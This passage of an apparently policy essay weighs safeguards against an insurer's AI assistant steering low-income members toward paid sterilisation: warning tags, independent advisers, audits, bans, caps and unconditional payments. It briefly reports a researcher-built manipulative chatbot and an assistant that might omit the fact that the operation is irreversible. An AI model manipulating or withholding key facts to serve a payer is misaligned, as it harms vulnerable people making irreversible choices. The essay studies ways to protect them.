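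This is a large effect from a single experiment, and the researchers measured beliefs, not decisions. They also built the manipulative chatbot themselves, whereas a tool for everyday use would have to infer an insurer's aims from the outside. The tool would also have little to highlight when the assistant left something out. The insurer has no reason to install such a tool, so it would probably have to come from a regulator, a phone maker or a consumer group.

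Disclosure doesn't always help. Labels and a warning made no clear difference when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot recommended sponsored e-books. Smith and colleagues cite earlier studies in which disclosure led people to give biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. People may feel this pressure because refusing can seem like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

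How specific a warning is may explain some of the difference. A "Sponsored" label shows that someone has paid but not how that affects what the chatbot says, while the new interface points out the sentence meant to frighten people. Twelve people who tried an early version mostly ignored a side panel listing every tactic used so far, because it contained too much, but they read short tags under individual messages. Too many warnings could also make people distrust good advice, including a true statement that the operation is permanent.

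### Separating the payer from the adviser

If the assistant's advice is suspect because its owner profits from one answer, the member could get advice from somebody else. The judges in *Etridge* chose a similar solution for wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts. Here, the member would discuss the operation with a doctor or service that earns the same whatever she decides, preferably before she hears about the $3,000.

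There seems to be no trial of separation itself. The closest trial, *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* (Borrero, Mosley and colleagues, 2024), tested an independent source of information on 350 low-income patients considering sterilisation. Half used a website with videos, exercises to help them work out what mattered to them, and a comparison of contraceptives. Most people took about 15 minutes to use it. The other half received only their usual care.

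| Share who knew that sterilisation isn't easily reversible | Decision aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the first session | 90% | 39% |
| In the third trimester | 76% | 54% |

People who used the aid also felt somewhat less conflicted about the decision. The gap in knowledge narrowed over time, partly because the usual-care group learned more as their pregnancies went on, but it didn't close.

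The 39% figure is alarming on its own, because these women were already considering the operation and most didn't know the most important fact about it. Borrero and colleagues also cite a study of women who had already had the operation, nearly half of whom wrongly believed that a doctor could easily restore their fertility. An assistant that said nothing about reversal would leave many members with a false belief, even though the insurer did nothing to create it.

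The trial can't show whether independent advice protects people from a payer, because nobody was offering these women money.

An independent adviser may have biases too. *Patient Preferences or Provider Pressure?* uses the term "downward contraceptive coercion" for doctors pressuring patients not to use birth control, and cites research on doctors who refuse sterilisation because they assume the patient will want children later. So the adviser should be able to inform the member and ask her hard questions, but not veto her decision.

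### Rules for the software that sets the offer

Four other proposals deal with the company's control over who gets an offer and how much it is worth. No trial has tested any of them with payments for a major life choice.

**One safeguard is to make the insurer publish a single offer for everyone.** The member would then know that nobody had calculated it from her overdue bills, and journalists and regulators could see it too. Checking compliance would be easy and inexpensive. The insurer could still post a low offer, so this rule wouldn't guarantee a fair one.

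**One safeguard is to forbid rewards based on hardship.** A company could still offer different amounts for other reasons, such as travel costs. But if an insurer removes late payments from its software's data, a member's postcode or how quickly she replies may reveal nearly as much. A useful rule would therefore require checking whether members in debt receive lower offers than otherwise similar members.

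**An outside committee could review the scheme before launch.** It could ask what the payment is for, what the assistant will say and what happens to people who refuse, much as an ethics committee does for medical research. Its members would need to understand the software. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) cites a survey in which people who work on AI ethics found it particularly hard to turn principles into design measures. The paper offers training and a checklist, but acknowledges critics' concern that checklists encourage box-ticking. A committee that only ticked boxes could make the insurer's scheme look safer than it is.

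**One safeguard is to audit who accepts these offers and who later regrets it.** Suppose the insurer makes the offer to 1,000 members with low incomes and 1,000 with high incomes, and 60 of the poorer members accept but only 20 of the richer ones. That alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because $3,000 is worth more to someone who has less. If 12 of the 60 and 4 of the 20 later regret accepting, the rate is 20% in both groups. If 24 and 2 regret it, the rates are 40% and 10%, and the money has probably led some poorer women into operations they didn't want. An auditor would need larger numbers, which would take years to collect, during which the software might make thousands more offers.

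Auditors can get some answers sooner by asking patients about facts. Woskie and Roseman point out that a government or clinic will say no if asked whether it coerces people. They prefer to ask women whether anyone told them about other methods, side effects, and what to do if side effects occurred. In 29 countries with comparable data, only 28% of sterilised women had been told all three. An auditor of the insurer's scheme could also ask members whether they would have had the operation without the money.

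Any audit by income needs income data, which the insurer could misuse. Collecting data also doesn't help if nobody looks at it. The US consent form asks patients for their race and ethnicity, partly as a possible way to spot abuse, but CECA says that by all available reports nobody uses the answers.

### Do restrictions take choices away from poor people?

All these rules do some harm, and poor people may bear most of it. The member with savings can have the operation without the insurer's money, but the member behind on her rent has few ways to raise $3,000, and a ban removes one of them while she still owes the rent. She may have decided, after careful thought, that she would rather be sterilised than evicted. It seems insulting to tell her that she is too poor to make that decision, especially if the people who say so have never offered to help with the rent. Such harm already occurs when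 women miss operations they want because of a Medicaid form.

Some safeguards avoid this objection. A rule against hiding the evidence on regret gives her better information, and a rule against threatening her health cover protects something she already has, so neither overrides her judgement. The insurer might respond by withdrawing the offer, but members lose little if it was profitable only when they were misinformed.

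A ban on an honest offer is harder to defend. One argument for such a ban is that an extra option can make someone worse off even if she is free to refuse it. Before the offer existed, the member couldn't pay. Afterwards, her husband or landlord can say she could have paid and chose not to, and a welfare office might expect her to take the money before it helps her. This risk seems serious if such offers become common, but small if they are rare and private.

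Another reply is that she may want a child in ten years, and her future self has no say in the decision today. This argument is openly paternalistic. It supports a month's delay much better than a permanent ban, because a delay does her little harm if she still wants the operation afterwards. We let competent adults make other irreversible decisions for money, such as taking dangerous jobs.

A third reply is that the real injustice is her poverty, and society should deal with it directly. I'd be persuaded by this if the help came first. A ban without help leaves her with the same debt and one fewer way to repay it.

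Excluding only members in debt would be worse in some ways than a rule for everyone. Writing about emotional chatbots, Xu and colleagues argue that labelling a group as vulnerable stigmatises its members and gives others licence to override what they say they need. Labelling also misses people who are in trouble but don't match the label. A debt exclusion would likewise turn away a woman in debt who had wanted the operation for years, and let through one with no debts who was trying to escape a violent partner.

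### Banning the offer, capping it or removing the condition

The choice between these policies looks different for a woman who already wants to be sterilised than for one who would agree only because she needs money for rent.

| Policy | She already wants the operation | She would agree only to pay her rent |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 if she is sterilised | Operation and $3,000 | Rent paid, fertility lost |
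| Ban on payment | Operation, no money | Fertility kept, rent still owed |
| Cap of $100 | Operation and $100 | Probably refuses, rent still owed |
| $3,000 whatever she decides | Operation and $3,000 | Rent paid, fertility kept |

A ban on incentive payments is the easiest policy to enforce, because an inspector only has to find the payment, not judge anyone's state of mind. It makes the most sense where honest offers are hard to tell from threats, as in a prison, or where officials have quotas.

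A cap on payments is a compromise with little support from the medical trials, and it doesn't work very well here. If $100 is too little to tempt anyone, a $100 cap is nearly a ban. Anyone it does tempt is probably desperate, and the cap reduces what she is paid for the operation.

Removing the condition is the best policy for both women. The second can pay her landlord and decide separately about children, so she no longer has to serve the insurer's purposes to keep her home. The drawback is the cost. The original offer costs the insurer $150,000 if 50 of 1,000 members would accept it, while giving $3,000 to all 1,000 would cost $3 million. An insurer that only wants to avoid paying for births would drop the scheme, with the same result as a ban.

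The insurer could loosen the condition more cheaply. It could pay members $100 to attend an independent consultation, whatever they decide afterwards, which would cost at most $100,000 for 1,000 members. It could also pay the same for an implant or a coil as for sterilisation, as Project Prevention eventually did, so that nobody has to choose a permanent method to get the money. This would still reward women for not having children, but those who chose an implant or a coil could change their minds.
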